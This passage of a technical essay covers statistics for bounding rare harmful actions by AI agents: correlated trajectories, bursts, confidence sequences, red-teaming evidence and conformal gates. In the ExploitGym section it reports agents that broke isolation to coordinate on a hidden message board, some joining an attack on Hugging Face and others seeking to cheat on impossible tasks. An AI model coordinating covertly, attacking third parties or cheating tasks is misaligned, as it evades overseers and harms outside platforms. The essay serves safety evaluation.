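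Correlations this high are unusual in the fields that developed the correction. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations between 0 and 0.20. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ for task success in seven collections of agent trajectories. The values ranged from 0.25 for tool-use dialogues to about 0.8 for two sets of web tasks, excluding one collection with only 21 trajectories. One collection held 520 terminal sessions on 13 tasks, and with ρ = 0.43 its effective number was 30.

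### Why three calculations give three bounds

The design effect describes the variance of an estimated rate. When a test finds no failures, the bound on the rate depends instead on the probability of that result, which depends on how the risk varies from task to task.

A common choice is the beta-binomial model. It gives each task its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The overall rate is p = a/(a + b), and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that m runs on one task are all clean is

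b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

At ρ = 0.3, a + b is 2.33. Raising the product to the power of 400, because there are 400 tasks, and setting the result equal to 0.05 gives a ≈ 0.00225. The bound on p is then about 9.6 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the bound from the design effect.

The gap comes from averaging the number of failures per task in two ways. In the beta-binomial model, tasks with at least one failure in 50 runs have 6.4 failures on average. The chance of a test with no failures depends on this ordinary average, so the 20,000 trajectories are equivalent to about 20,000/6.4, or 3,100, independent ones. Variance depends on squared failure counts, which give a task with 40 failures far more weight than a task with one. Weighting each task by its number of failures gives an average of 15.7, which is the design effect.

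Other patterns have the same ρ. Suppose the agent causes harm in 30% of runs on a few tasks and never on the rest. Then ρ is again about 0.3, but the agent causes harm in about 15 of 50 runs on each dangerous task, and the bound is 2.2 × 10⁻³. No pattern with this ρ gives a noticeably higher bound, so with hundreds of tasks the design-effect figure is safe if ρ is right. The beta-binomial figure also requires the beta shape to be right.

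Even in the worst case, where the task alone decides the outcome, the bound is 7.5 × 10⁻³. This bound needs no assumption about ρ, because the developer can pick one run from each task in advance and discard the other 49. That leaves 400 independent clean trajectories if the tasks are independent draws.

| ρ | Effective number by design effect | Design-effect bound | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
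| 0 | 20,000 | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 3,390 | 0.088% | 0.043% |
| 0.3 | 1,270 | 0.24% | 0.096% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 0.60% | 0.37% |
| 1 | 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |

The choice of ρ therefore moves the bound by a factor of up to 50, but ρ can't be estimated from a test with no failures. The estimate is the variance between tasks divided by the total variance, and both are zero. The same problem occurs in health surveys. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, note that the effective sample size is undefined when a survey finds no cases. Under their standard, staff use the raw sample size and refer the estimate to a reviewer. For an agent test, using the raw sample size gives the top row of the table, which is the most optimistic.

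Using the ρ measured for a more common behaviour, such as task success, is hard to justify. One agent might delete a database only when a particular file contains a misleading instruction, and then do so almost every time, which puts ρ near 1. Another might delete it through a random slip that is equally unlikely on every task, which puts ρ near 0. Either agent could have a ρ of 0.5 for task success. Unless the developer has evidence about the harmful event itself, the worst-case figure of 0.75% seems the right figure to report.

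### A certificate that treated related trajectories as independent

Gan and colleagues give an example of what happens without this correction. They studied how much of the grading of agent trajectories a model judge could take over. They define a certificate as a threshold on the judge's score with a guarantee, at 95% confidence, that errors among the automatically graded trajectories stay below a chosen limit. The standard version applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to the judge's errors as if the trajectories were independent. Conformal methods make the related assumption that trajectories are exchangeable.

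The failure appeared in a set of 512 web trajectories, with eight runs by each of two agents on each of 32 tasks. The ρ for task success was 0.80, so the effective number of trajectories was 39. With an error limit of 20%, the standard certificate allowed the judge to grade 98% of the trajectories. Gan and colleagues then resampled the 32 tasks with replacement 3,000 times and recomputed the error each time. The error exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the resamples, although the certificate was supposed to keep this figure to at most 5%. With an error limit of 10%, the figure was 6.9%. For every other combination of judge and collection, it was at most 3.2%.

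This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the promise concerns the judge's true error rate over all tasks, while resampling shows how much the error varies between sets of 32 tasks. Gan and colleagues also report simulations that weaken their own case. When they simulated data with a known true error, the standard certificate stayed within its 5% allowance throughout, even in three designs meant to break it. Each certificate tests 40 possible thresholds and divides its allowance for error among them, which makes it considerably more cautious than it needs to be. A developer who grades a new batch of a few dozen tasks still faces the variation that the resampling found.

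Their replacement, TaskBoot, resamples whole tasks and accepts a threshold only if the error stays under the limit in nearly all the resamples. In the simulations, the error exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials, even with as few as 20 tasks. TaskBoot works for errors that occur fairly often, but it can't bound a failure rate when the test found no failures. Resampling 400 tasks without a failure always gives 400 tasks without a failure, so the computed bound would be zero. The method also needs a reasonable number of tasks. In the collection of 21 trajectories, which covered seven tasks, TaskBoot certified 62% of the grading where every other method certified none, and Gan and colleagues set that result aside.

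### Failures that come in bursts

Grouping by task doesn't help when earlier trajectories affect later ones. Suppose an agent with a persistent memory wrongly notes that a production database is a disposable copy. It may delete databases in one trajectory after another, across many tasks, until somebody corrects the note.

Block methods handle dependence between trajectories by cutting the log into consecutive blocks and treating each block as one observation. The blocks must be much longer than the mixing time, which is the number of trajectories after which earlier trajectories have almost no influence on later ones. More precisely, let A be any event determined by the trajectories up to some point, and let B be any event that depends only on trajectories at least ℓ later. The largest possible difference between P(A and B) and P(A)P(B) measures the dependence that remains across a gap of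 ℓ trajectories, and the mixing time is the smallest ℓ for which this difference is negligible.

If the mixing time is about 20 trajectories, blocks of 500 are nearly independent. A continuous log of 20,000 clean trajectories gives 40 clean blocks, so at most 7.2% of blocks contain an event. A month of a million trajectories has 2,000 blocks, so up to about 144 of them could contain an event. That is close to the 150 events allowed by the simple bound, but one block can hold many events, so the clean test in effect bounds the number of bursts.

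Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare large values, has a measure for this called the extremal index, θ. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, derive it from blocks. A block of r trajectories contains rp events on average, so the mean number of events in those blocks that have any is

rp / P(the block contains an event) = 1/θ.

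The extremal index, θ, is therefore the reciprocal of the mean cluster size, in the limit of rare events and long blocks. It equals 1 when events occur singly. In one of their examples, each value in a series is the largest of three consecutive random numbers. An extreme number then appears three times in a row, so θ is 1/3.

Robert (2008), in *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values*, describes the limiting pattern. Bursts arrive independently of one another, at a rate of θp per trajectory, and each contains a random number of events. The chance of no events in n trajectories is e^(−θpn), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

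p ≤ 3/(θn).

If the agent with the false note produces an average of 20 harmful trajectories per burst, θ is 0.05. The 20,000 clean trajectories then count as 1,000 independent ones, and the bound is 3 × 10⁻³. θ equals the reciprocal of the mean burst size only under mild technical conditions, and *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index* (2018) describes processes for which the equality fails.

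When a log contains failures, the developer can estimate θ by dividing the number of bursts by the number of failures. The estimate depends on how bursts are defined. One rule puts two failures in the same burst if fewer than a chosen number of clean trajectories separate them. If trajectories 100, 101, 103 and 160 fail, a cut-off of five gives two bursts and θ = 0.5, while a cut-off of 100 gives one burst and θ = 0.25. A log without failures gives no estimate of either θ or ρ. Martingale bounds use the hazard at each trajectory, so they don't require choosing blocks, but they too need some limit on how the hazard can change.

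Many tests erase the agent's memory before each trajectory, which makes the trajectories more nearly independent but removes the bursts that would occur in deployment. The test then measures the hazard for an agent with an empty memory. A developer who plans to deploy the agent with memory needs long test sequences with the memory left on, where each sequence is one independent observation.

### The average rate and the chance of a bad month

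Two agents with the same average event rate can have very different monthly counts. Suppose each runs a million trajectories a month and causes one event a month on average. The first agent's events are independent, while the second's come in bursts of exactly 20.

| | Independent events | Bursts of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average events per month | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one event in a month | 63% | 4.9% |
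| Chance of ten or more events in a month | about 1 in 9 million | 4.9% |

If a single event is already a catastrophe, the second agent is safer at the same average rate. If the harm grows with each event, or if the company can repair only a few databases at once, the second agent may be worse. A developer should therefore decide whether to bound the average number of events or the chance of a month with more than some number of them.

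Bursts matter less than the previous bounds suggest when estimating the chance of at least one event. That chance depends on the rate of bursts, θp, which a clean test bounds at 3/n for any θ. The simple bound therefore still works for this purpose, as long as the test is much longer than the mixing time and the agent runs the same way as in deployment. It doesn't work for repeated runs of test tasks, which need the full correction. The test runs each task 50 times, but users bring mostly new tasks, so dangerous tasks turn up one at a time in deployment.

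### When the whole run is one observation

Trajectories can be dependent across an entire test. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It meant to keep the agents fully isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

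Counting by trajectory gives about 700 harmful events. If they were independent, the estimated rate would have a relative standard error of about 4%. But the attack grew out of one message board. The agents shared a package repository through which they could see one another's activity, and those that looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. For estimating how often such an attack happens, the incident is much closer to one event in one run than to 700 independent events, so the relative standard error is around 100%.

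Launching more agents didn't provide new independent observations either, because many agents in the further batches started on July 10 and 11 joined the existing board. A repeat of the experiment could go very differently if no agent noticed the shared repository in the first hours, or if the impossible tasks were removed beforehand.

The same reasoning applies to a clean result. Suppose 20,000 agents share infrastructure and none takes part in a coordinated attack. This may still count as thousands of observations for a behaviour that any agent would carry out alone, but it is only one clean run for coordinated behaviour. The 95% upper bound on the share of runs with an attack is then 95%, which is too high to be useful. Getting that bound below 10% takes 29 clean runs, each on separate infrastructure.

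Small tests can also underestimate the rate, because an agent's chance of joining an attack depends on how many others have already joined. Fifty agents might never set up a message board that tens of thousands would find within a day. The rate per trajectory then rises with the number of agents running at once, and neither ρ nor θ measured on the small test would correct for this. The developer has to test at the scale of deployment, or block every channel between agents in both the test and deployment and check the logs to confirm that the agents did not communicate.

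## Tasks chosen adaptively or by an adversary

The calculations so far assumed that the developer fixed the tasks and their number before the test began. In practice, testers react to results as they arrive. They may stop early because the results look good, or choose the next task based on earlier ones, for example by writing variations on a task where the agent nearly deleted something. They may also leave the choice to an adversary, a person or program that searches for tasks on which the agent fails. Early stopping changes how many trajectories a test contains. Adaptive choice also changes which tasks the results describe, and an adversary picks tasks that ordinary users would rarely give the agent.

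### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent's failure rate is below 1% and tests 299 trajectories, which is enough if none fail. If one fails, the developer extends the test to 473, which is enough with one failure. If a second fails, the developer extends it to 628, which is enough with two. Each of these tests alone would wrongly pass an agent with a true rate of 1% about 5% of the time. But with three chances, such an agent passes at least one test about 9% of the time. If the developer were willing to keep extending the test indefinitely, the agent would be certain to pass eventually.

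Statisticians have discussed this mistake since at least the 1940s, when William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception, according to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022). The paper also cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. Agent evaluation has the same problem. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulated a leaderboard on which the evaluator repeatedly checked an ordinary confidence interval and stopped as soon as it looked favourable. When there was no real effect, this procedure still reported one 61% of the time.

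A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives a bound after each trajectory, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold at once. The tester can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. When Li and colleagues recomputed the leaderboard claims with a confidence sequence, nearly all the false ones disappeared.

### The 3/n bound without independence

For a test without failures, the simple bound of 3/n is already a confidence sequence, and it needs neither independent trajectories nor tasks fixed in advance. Let X_i be 1 if trajectory i contains the harmful event and 0 if it does not. Let h_i be its hazard, now conditional on the task the tester has just chosen as well as on all the earlier trajectories. The tester may choose that task by any rule that uses only the past. Now define

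M_n = (1 − X_1)/(1 − h_1) × (1 − X_2)/(1 − h_2) × … × (1 − X_n)/(1 − h_n).

Given the past, the i-th factor equals 1/(1 − h_i) with probability 1 − h_i, and 0 with probability h_i. Its mean is therefore 1, so M is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. M describes the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets everything, at fair odds, that the next trajectory will be clean.

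Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits the chance that such a gambler ever gets rich. Someone who starts with 1, plays at fair odds and never goes into debt has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 1/δ. Fair odds keep the expected final wealth at 1 or less, but if the probability of reaching 1/δ were above δ, the expected final wealth would be above 1.

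As long as the record is clean, M_n is the product of the terms 1/(1 − h_i). Because −ln(1 − h) is at least h, the logarithm of M_n is at least the sum of the hazards. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n < ln(1/δ)

at every n for which the record is still clean. For δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 3.0, and dividing by n gives an average hazard below 3/n. Freedman (1973) proved a more general result in *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*. For dependent events, he showed that few occurrences together with a large sum of conditional probabilities is exponentially unlikely.

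A developer who has seen no failures can therefore stop at any time, even if n was not fixed beforehand. But each restart after a failure gives the gambler a new unit of wealth, and so adds another 5% chance of a false bound. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is one in 1,000 and the developer's patches have no effect. Each set of 3,000 trajectories has about a 5% chance of containing no failures, which would give a bound slightly below the true rate. Over 20 attempts, the chance of getting at least one such set is 64%.

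The developer can keep the guarantee by dividing δ among the attempts. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this for an unlimited series of updated control policies, each tested before deployment. In the simplest version of the scheme, attempt k receives a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of δ, so the total never exceeds δ. For a clean test at 95% confidence overall, the bound is 3.7/n on the first attempt, 5.5/n on the third and 7.7/n on the tenth. This increase is modest for ten attempts, but the guarantee holds only if the developer counts every attempt.

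The result also doesn't hold if testers remove trajectories after seeing how they ended. For example, a team selects on the outcome if it investigates only its failed runs and discards those where the environment was misconfigured. To avoid this, it needs to check the other runs for the same fault or set the exclusion rule beforehand.

### Why related tasks still need a wider bound

The same 20,000 clean trajectories on 400 tasks give two bounds, and both are correct because they limit different quantities. The design-effect calculation allows a rate of up to 0.75% if the task alone decides the outcome. The martingale argument gives a bound of 0.015% under any dependence, but this bound applies only to the average hazard of the trajectories that the developer actually ran.

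Suppose the task alone determines the outcome, and a share p of tasks is dangerous. The first run on each task has hazard p. If that run is clean, the task must be safe, so the other 49 runs have hazard zero. The hazards across all 400 tasks then sum to 400p. If that sum is below 3, p is below 0.75%, as before. The average hazard over all 20,000 trajectories is 50 times smaller than p only because 49 of every 50 were repeat runs on tasks already shown to be safe.

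In less extreme cases the hazard falls gradually. Under the beta-binomial model with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, an agent at the bound has a hazard of 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ on the first run of a task. If every earlier run was clean, the hazard falls to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ by the fiftieth run, and the average over the fifty runs is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Users mostly bring new tasks, so the first-run hazard is the one that matters in deployment.

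An average can also hide a few extreme cases. A summed hazard of just under 3 is compatible with one trajectory that had nearly a 95% chance of harm but happened to end well, if all the others had almost no chance of harm. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021), which tests whether one forecaster of baseball games beats another, discusses the same limitation. Its confidence sequence covers the average advantage so far, without assuming that the advantage stays constant from game to game. It shows which forecaster has done better on average, but not whether that forecaster is better at every game.

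### Runs with failures

After a single failure, M_n stays at zero because the gambler staked everything. A gambler who stakes only part of the money still has some left to bet. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) use this idea in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* to build confidence sequences for averages.

For every candidate rate m, imagine a gambler who bets that failures are rarer than m, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly m. In the one-sided form that Tangri and Calliess use, the gambler's wealth after n trajectories is

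K_n(m) = [1 + λ_1(m − X_1)] × … × [1 + λ_n(m − X_n)],

where each bet λ_i lies between 0 and 1/(1 − m) and may depend on earlier outcomes, but not on X_i itself. If m is the true rate, every factor has mean 1, so by Ville's inequality this gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The developer rules out each m whose gambler has reached 20, and the upper bound is the largest m that remains.

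The bets are easier to follow if we write λ as c/(1 − cm), where c is a stake between 0 and 1. A clean trajectory then multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − cm), and a failure multiplies it by (1 − c)/(1 − cm). Setting c = 1 gives the all-or-nothing gambler, who loses everything at the first failure.

For example, suppose m = 1%, c = 0.5, and only trajectory 200 fails. Each clean trajectory raises the wealth by about 0.5%, so it reaches 2.71 after 199. The failure cuts it to 1.36. It then reaches 20 at trajectory 736, when the developer can rule out a rate of 1%. The all-or-nothing gambler would have had 7.4 just before the failure and nothing afterwards. A test of fixed size needs only 473 trajectories to rule out 1% with one failure, so being able to stop at any time takes 263 more trajectories here.

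The guarantee holds for every stake that the gambler chooses without seeing the next outcome. Chen and Weng (2026), who use simulators to choose the bets for robot tests in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, point out that a bad simulator widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. The best stake is the one that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a principle known as the Kelly rule. For an event that either happens or doesn't, with true rate p, it is

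c = (m − p)/(m(1 − p)), or about 1 − p/m.

Ruling out a candidate therefore calls for a stake of about 0.9 if it is ten times the true rate, and about 0.5 if it is twice the true rate. Since p is unknown, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set each bet from the mean and variance observed so far. They also cap each bet, and suggest a cap of a half or three quarters of the largest permitted bet. These caps suit common outcomes but loosen the bound for rare ones. With a cap of one half, a test with no catastrophic actions gives an upper bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n.

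Their method assumes that every observation has the same mean given the past. It allows an adversary to choose each observation's distribution after seeing the bets, provided that the mean stays fixed. But if each outcome is either 0 or 1, the mean determines the distribution, so the adversary has no choice to make. A real adversary changes the hazard by finding more dangerous tasks.

Keeping the stake c constant solves this. The product of the terms (1 − cX_i)/(1 − ch_i) has mean 1 for any sequence of hazards, and the earlier argument then gives, after k failures,

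h_1 + … + h_n < [ln(1/δ) + k ln(1/(1 − c))]/c.

As before, dividing by n bounds the average hazard of the tasks actually run. The developer must choose c before the test. The developer can also split the initial unit of wealth between two gamblers with different stakes, because the sum of their wealth is still a martingale with mean 1. The table gives the resulting 95% limits on the summed hazard. The first column of limits is the Clopper-Pearson bound for independent trajectories and a fixed n.

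| Failures | Clopper-Pearson | Stake 0.9 | Stake 0.5 | Half at stake 1, half at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 28.9 | 19.9 | 21.2 |

A stake of 0.9 seems sensible when the developer expects no failures or perhaps one. With 20,000 trajectories and one failure, it gives an upper bound of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ on the average hazard, compared with 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the fixed-size test.

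Some confidence sequences rely on a normal approximation instead. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops one for the running average of means that change over time. This sequence works well for noisy scores, such as the poker winnings that Li and colleagues studied. But its width is proportional to the observed standard deviation. In a test without failures, that standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound on the failure rate would also be zero.

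### Getting back to the deployment mix

A developer who knows the probability of choosing each task can convert results on the chosen tasks into a bound on the failure rate in deployment. Suppose a task makes up a share d of deployment, the tester picks it with probability q, and the agent fails on it at rate r. Let X be 1 if a trajectory fails and 0 otherwise, and give the trajectory the weight w = d/q. The expected value of wX is the sum over all tasks of q × (d/q) × r, which simplifies to the sum of d × r, the deployment failure rate. This holds whatever happened in earlier trajectories, so the tester may change the selection probabilities after each one. The developer can then divide the weighted outcomes by the largest possible weight and apply the betting method to them. A similar correction works when the tester samples outputs from an altered version of the model.

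The method requires a record of the selection probabilities, which a person following a hunch can't supply, and every deployment task must have some chance of selection. One solution is to toss a coin before each trajectory, drawing a random deployment task on heads and letting the searcher choose on tails. If n trajectories include no catastrophic action, the upper bound on the deployment rate is about 6/n, the same as the random half would give alone.

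*CELEUS* (2026) uses selection weights to reduce the number of questions needed for ordinary benchmarking. It draws questions from a fixed pool, favouring those where its prediction of the model's score is likely to be wrong. It then weights each correction to the predictions by the inverse of the question's selection probability. The method reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated questions than the baselines. However, generalising from the pool to the wider population adds a margin of error that depends on the pool's size. With 20,000 questions and half of a 5% error allowance assigned to this step, the margin is about one percentage point, some 70 times the 3/n bound for 20,000 clean trajectories. That is acceptable for an accuracy score but far too wide for estimating the rate of a catastrophic action.

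Concentrating on risky tasks can make the bound worse. Suppose the developer considers 1% of deployment tasks risky because they involve production systems. It tests 10,000 risky tasks and 10,000 ordinary ones, and all 20,000 trajectories are clean. If the failure rate is r on risky tasks and s on ordinary tasks, the martingale result gives 10,000r + 10,000s < 3. The deployment rate is 0.01r + 0.99s, which is highest when r = 0, so the bound is 0.99 × 3/10,000, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

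Sampling in proportion to deployment, with 200 risky tasks and 19,800 ordinary ones, would have given 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The extra risky trajectories gave precise information about 1% of deployment but halved the evidence about the other 99%. Only an assumption about the ordinary tasks can make up for the lost evidence.

| Assumption about the failure rate on ordinary tasks | Bound on the deployment rate |
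|---|---|
| None | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| No higher than on risky tasks | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| At most a tenth of the rate on risky tasks | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| At most a hundredth of the rate on risky tasks | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The proportional design gives a bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ under all four assumptions. The risky-task design matches this if ordinary tasks are assumed to be no more dangerous than risky ones, and gives a tighter bound only if they are assumed to be much safer. That is often plausible, since few people would expect an agent to destroy a production database while formatting a spreadsheet. But the bound then depends mostly on the developer's judgment of which tasks are risky, so anyone reporting it should state the assumed ratio.

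Testing on risky tasks is still the better way to find failures. If the agent fails on one risky task in 1,000, then testing it on 10,000 risky tasks produces ten failures on average, while the 200 risky tasks in a proportional sample would probably produce none.

### What red-teaming proves

Red-teaming is the extreme case of this concentration. Red-teamers, who may be people or programs, search for any input that makes the agent fail, without trying to make their inputs representative of deployment.

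A failure found by a red team shows that the harmful event is possible and puts a lower bound on the worst-case rate. Suppose the team finds a task that makes the agent delete a database, runs it ten more times and sees seven deletions. The 95% lower limit on the harm rate for that task is 39%, which is also a lower limit on the highest rate across all tasks. The seven deletions exclude the original failure, because the team selected the task for having failed. This limit is little help in estimating the deployment rate, which also depends on how often users give the agent such a task.

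A search that finds no catastrophic action is harder to interpret. The martingale result still applies, so if a red-teamer who learns from each attempt makes 100 without causing a catastrophic action, the average hazard of those attempts is bounded at 3%. This bound covers only the attempts that person thought of. It doesn't limit what a more skilled attacker could find, or the rate of catastrophic actions in deployment.

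To draw a wider conclusion, the developer needs to know how good the searcher is. Kaur treats the whole campaign as one trial and asks how often it would find harm in an unsafe model and in an acceptably safe one. If those probabilities are 90% and 10%, a campaign that finds nothing is nine times as likely with the safe model. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to distinguish rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 equally well. But if the campaign also finds harm in 85% of acceptably safe models, finding nothing is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model, and five such results provide less evidence than one from the first campaign. A red team's high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that its failure to find harm is informative.

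Measuring the first probability requires a model known to have the dangerous behaviour, which Kaur calls a positive control. Suppose red-teamers who don't know which models are controls find the behaviour in nine of ten controls. The 95% lower limit on their success rate is 61%, so a single campaign could miss a similar unsafe model up to 39% of the time. This calculation assumes that the real fault is about as easy to find as the planted ones. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report red-teamers' success rate on them.

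Software testers have studied the narrower question of how likely a search that has found nothing is to find something on its next attempt. Fuzzing tools, or fuzzers, generate many inputs to try to make a program crash. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, use the chance that the next input reaches new code as an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a bug. They estimate the chance of reaching new code as the share of past inputs that reached code no other input has reached. If 3 out of 190 inputs did so, the estimate is about 2%. This method requires inputs to come from a fixed distribution, but many fuzzers choose new inputs based on the results of earlier ones.

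Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) examined such adaptive fuzzers in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. Because the search improves, the chance of finding a particular error rises over time, so estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusted them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer than estimated to reach the intended level of risk. This is consistent with the martingale bound, which limits the average hazard of the attempts so far but not the hazard of the next attempt. For example, a red-teamer who has just understood the agent's weakness may be about to succeed for the first time.

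The main argument for red-teaming is that it finds failures random sampling would almost never reach. Suppose an agent causes harm half the time on a kind of task that makes up one in 10 million deployment tasks. A random sample of 20,000 tasks has a 0.2% chance of including one. A person who guesses the weakness might find such a task in an afternoon. *CART* (2026), an automated system that uses each observed failure to decide what to test next, found a higher share of failures than fixed tests did for every model with a baseline for comparison. The same was true for agents. Those shares reflect how the system searched, not how often failures occur in ordinary use, and the paper says broader safety claims need several calibrated judges or human review.

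The argument is strongest when some users are hostile. If ordinary users send a million tasks a month, the dangerous kind would appear about once every ten months, but an attacker who discovers it can submit it a hundred times in a day. The average over past tasks is therefore a poor guide to the risk, which depends on the highest hazard that attackers can find and how often they exploit it. Random sampling from ordinary use can't measure this risk, however large the sample.

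Red-teaming can also improve the estimate for ordinary use. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) criticises red-teaming for often being episodic and recommends turning its discoveries into tests that developers can repeat on each new version. Developers can also search their usage logs for the kind of task that the red team found. If it appears 30 times in 10 million logged tasks, and the agent causes harm on at least 39% of them, these tasks alone add at least about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to the rate of harm per task. At a million trajectories a month, that is slightly more than one harmful event a month. A random test of 20,000 trajectories would miss harm this rare 98% of the time.

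## Conformal methods: setting a rule for when an agent may proceed

The bounds so far describe an agent as it is. A developer can also add a gate, a program that gives each trajectory a risk score and stops the agent or calls a person when the score is too high. Conformal risk control sets the score threshold so that the expected rate of harmful trajectories passing the gate stays below a target α. This holds whatever the agent's own rate of harm, which the method doesn't estimate.

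The method grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s. Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended this guarantee from missing the right answer to any bounded loss that shrinks as the rule becomes more cautious.

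### The rule and why it works

The developer first runs the agent n times with the gate switched off. Each of these calibration trajectories gets a risk score and a label, harmful or harmless. For a candidate threshold λ, the loss L_i(λ) is 1 if trajectory i is harmful and its score is at most λ, so that it would have passed the gate, and 0 otherwise. Raising λ lets more trajectories through, so it can never lower a loss. This property is called monotonicity. From a list of candidates fixed in advance, the developer takes the largest λ for which

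(1 + L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ))/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration trajectories and α = 1%, at most nine harmful ones may pass. The extra 1 in the numerator comes from assuming that the next trajectory will be harmful and will pass.

Suppose someone already knew how the next trajectory would turn out. They could choose the largest threshold λ* at which the average loss over all n + 1 trajectories is at most α. If the trajectories are exchangeable, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the one that came last, so the expected loss of the last one at λ* is at most α. The developer's rule assumes the worst about the next trajectory, so its threshold is never above λ* and, by monotonicity, its loss is never higher than at λ*. This argument doesn't depend on the agent or the quality of the score, so the guarantee holds even with a poor score, though the gate then blocks more harmless work.

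The guarantee depends on monotonicity. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct non-monotonic losses for which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that monotonicity makes the choice of threshold stable, and that this stability gives the guarantee. For agents, monotonicity fails if stopping can itself cause harm, for instance when the gate halts an agent halfway through moving a database.

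The guarantee of α applies to the share of all trajectories that are harmful and pass the gate. The harmful share of only those that pass can be higher. If the gate blocks 90% of trajectories, it can reach ten times α.

### No target below 1/(n + 1)

Even if no harmful trajectory passes, the left side of the rule equals 1/(n + 1). *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), a study of gates for agents that use tools, notes that no threshold qualifies when α is smaller than 1/(n + 1). The developer can then only block everything or collect more data. A target of 10⁻⁴ requires at least 9,999 calibration trajectories.

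Harm can also be so rare that none of the calibration trajectories is harmful, which makes the score irrelevant. Every threshold on the list then qualifies, and the rule picks the highest, which lets everything through, so the developer has only run an ordinary test without failures. The score can help when the calibration data contain failures. For example, if the agent causes harm in one trajectory in 1,000, about 30 of 30,000 calibration trajectories will be harmful. At α = 10⁻⁴ the rule allows two of the 30 to pass, so a good score could reduce the harm rate more than tenfold. Adding staged failures to the calibration data wouldn't help, because the data would no longer be exchangeable with deployment.

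The guarantee is also weaker than a 95% bound, because it averages over possible calibration sets as well as over the next trajectory. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the developer uses 9,999 calibration trajectories with α = 10⁻⁴. About 13.5% of such calibration sets contain no failures, and the rule then lets every trajectory through, so the agent fails at twice the target rate. The guarantee still holds because, with the other calibration sets, the gate blocks enough trajectories to bring the average failure rate below α. But a developer calibrates only once and may get a set with no failures.

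*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) offers a stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the chosen threshold has an expected loss of at most α. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the loss at every threshold, then picks the most permissive threshold for which the bound is below α both there and at every more cautious threshold. For losses that are either 0 or 1, the paper recommends the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound, which leads to the rule of three. For rare events, the stronger guarantee requires three times as much data, although *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) calls the two guarantees only "slightly different".

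| Target α | Clean trajectories for a guarantee on average | Clean trajectories for a 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 | about 3 million |

These numbers are counts of exchangeable trajectories. If the calibration data are 50 runs on each of 400 tasks and users bring new tasks, we can safely count only one run per task, so the lowest possible target is 1/401, or about 0.25%.

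### Scoring whole trajectories

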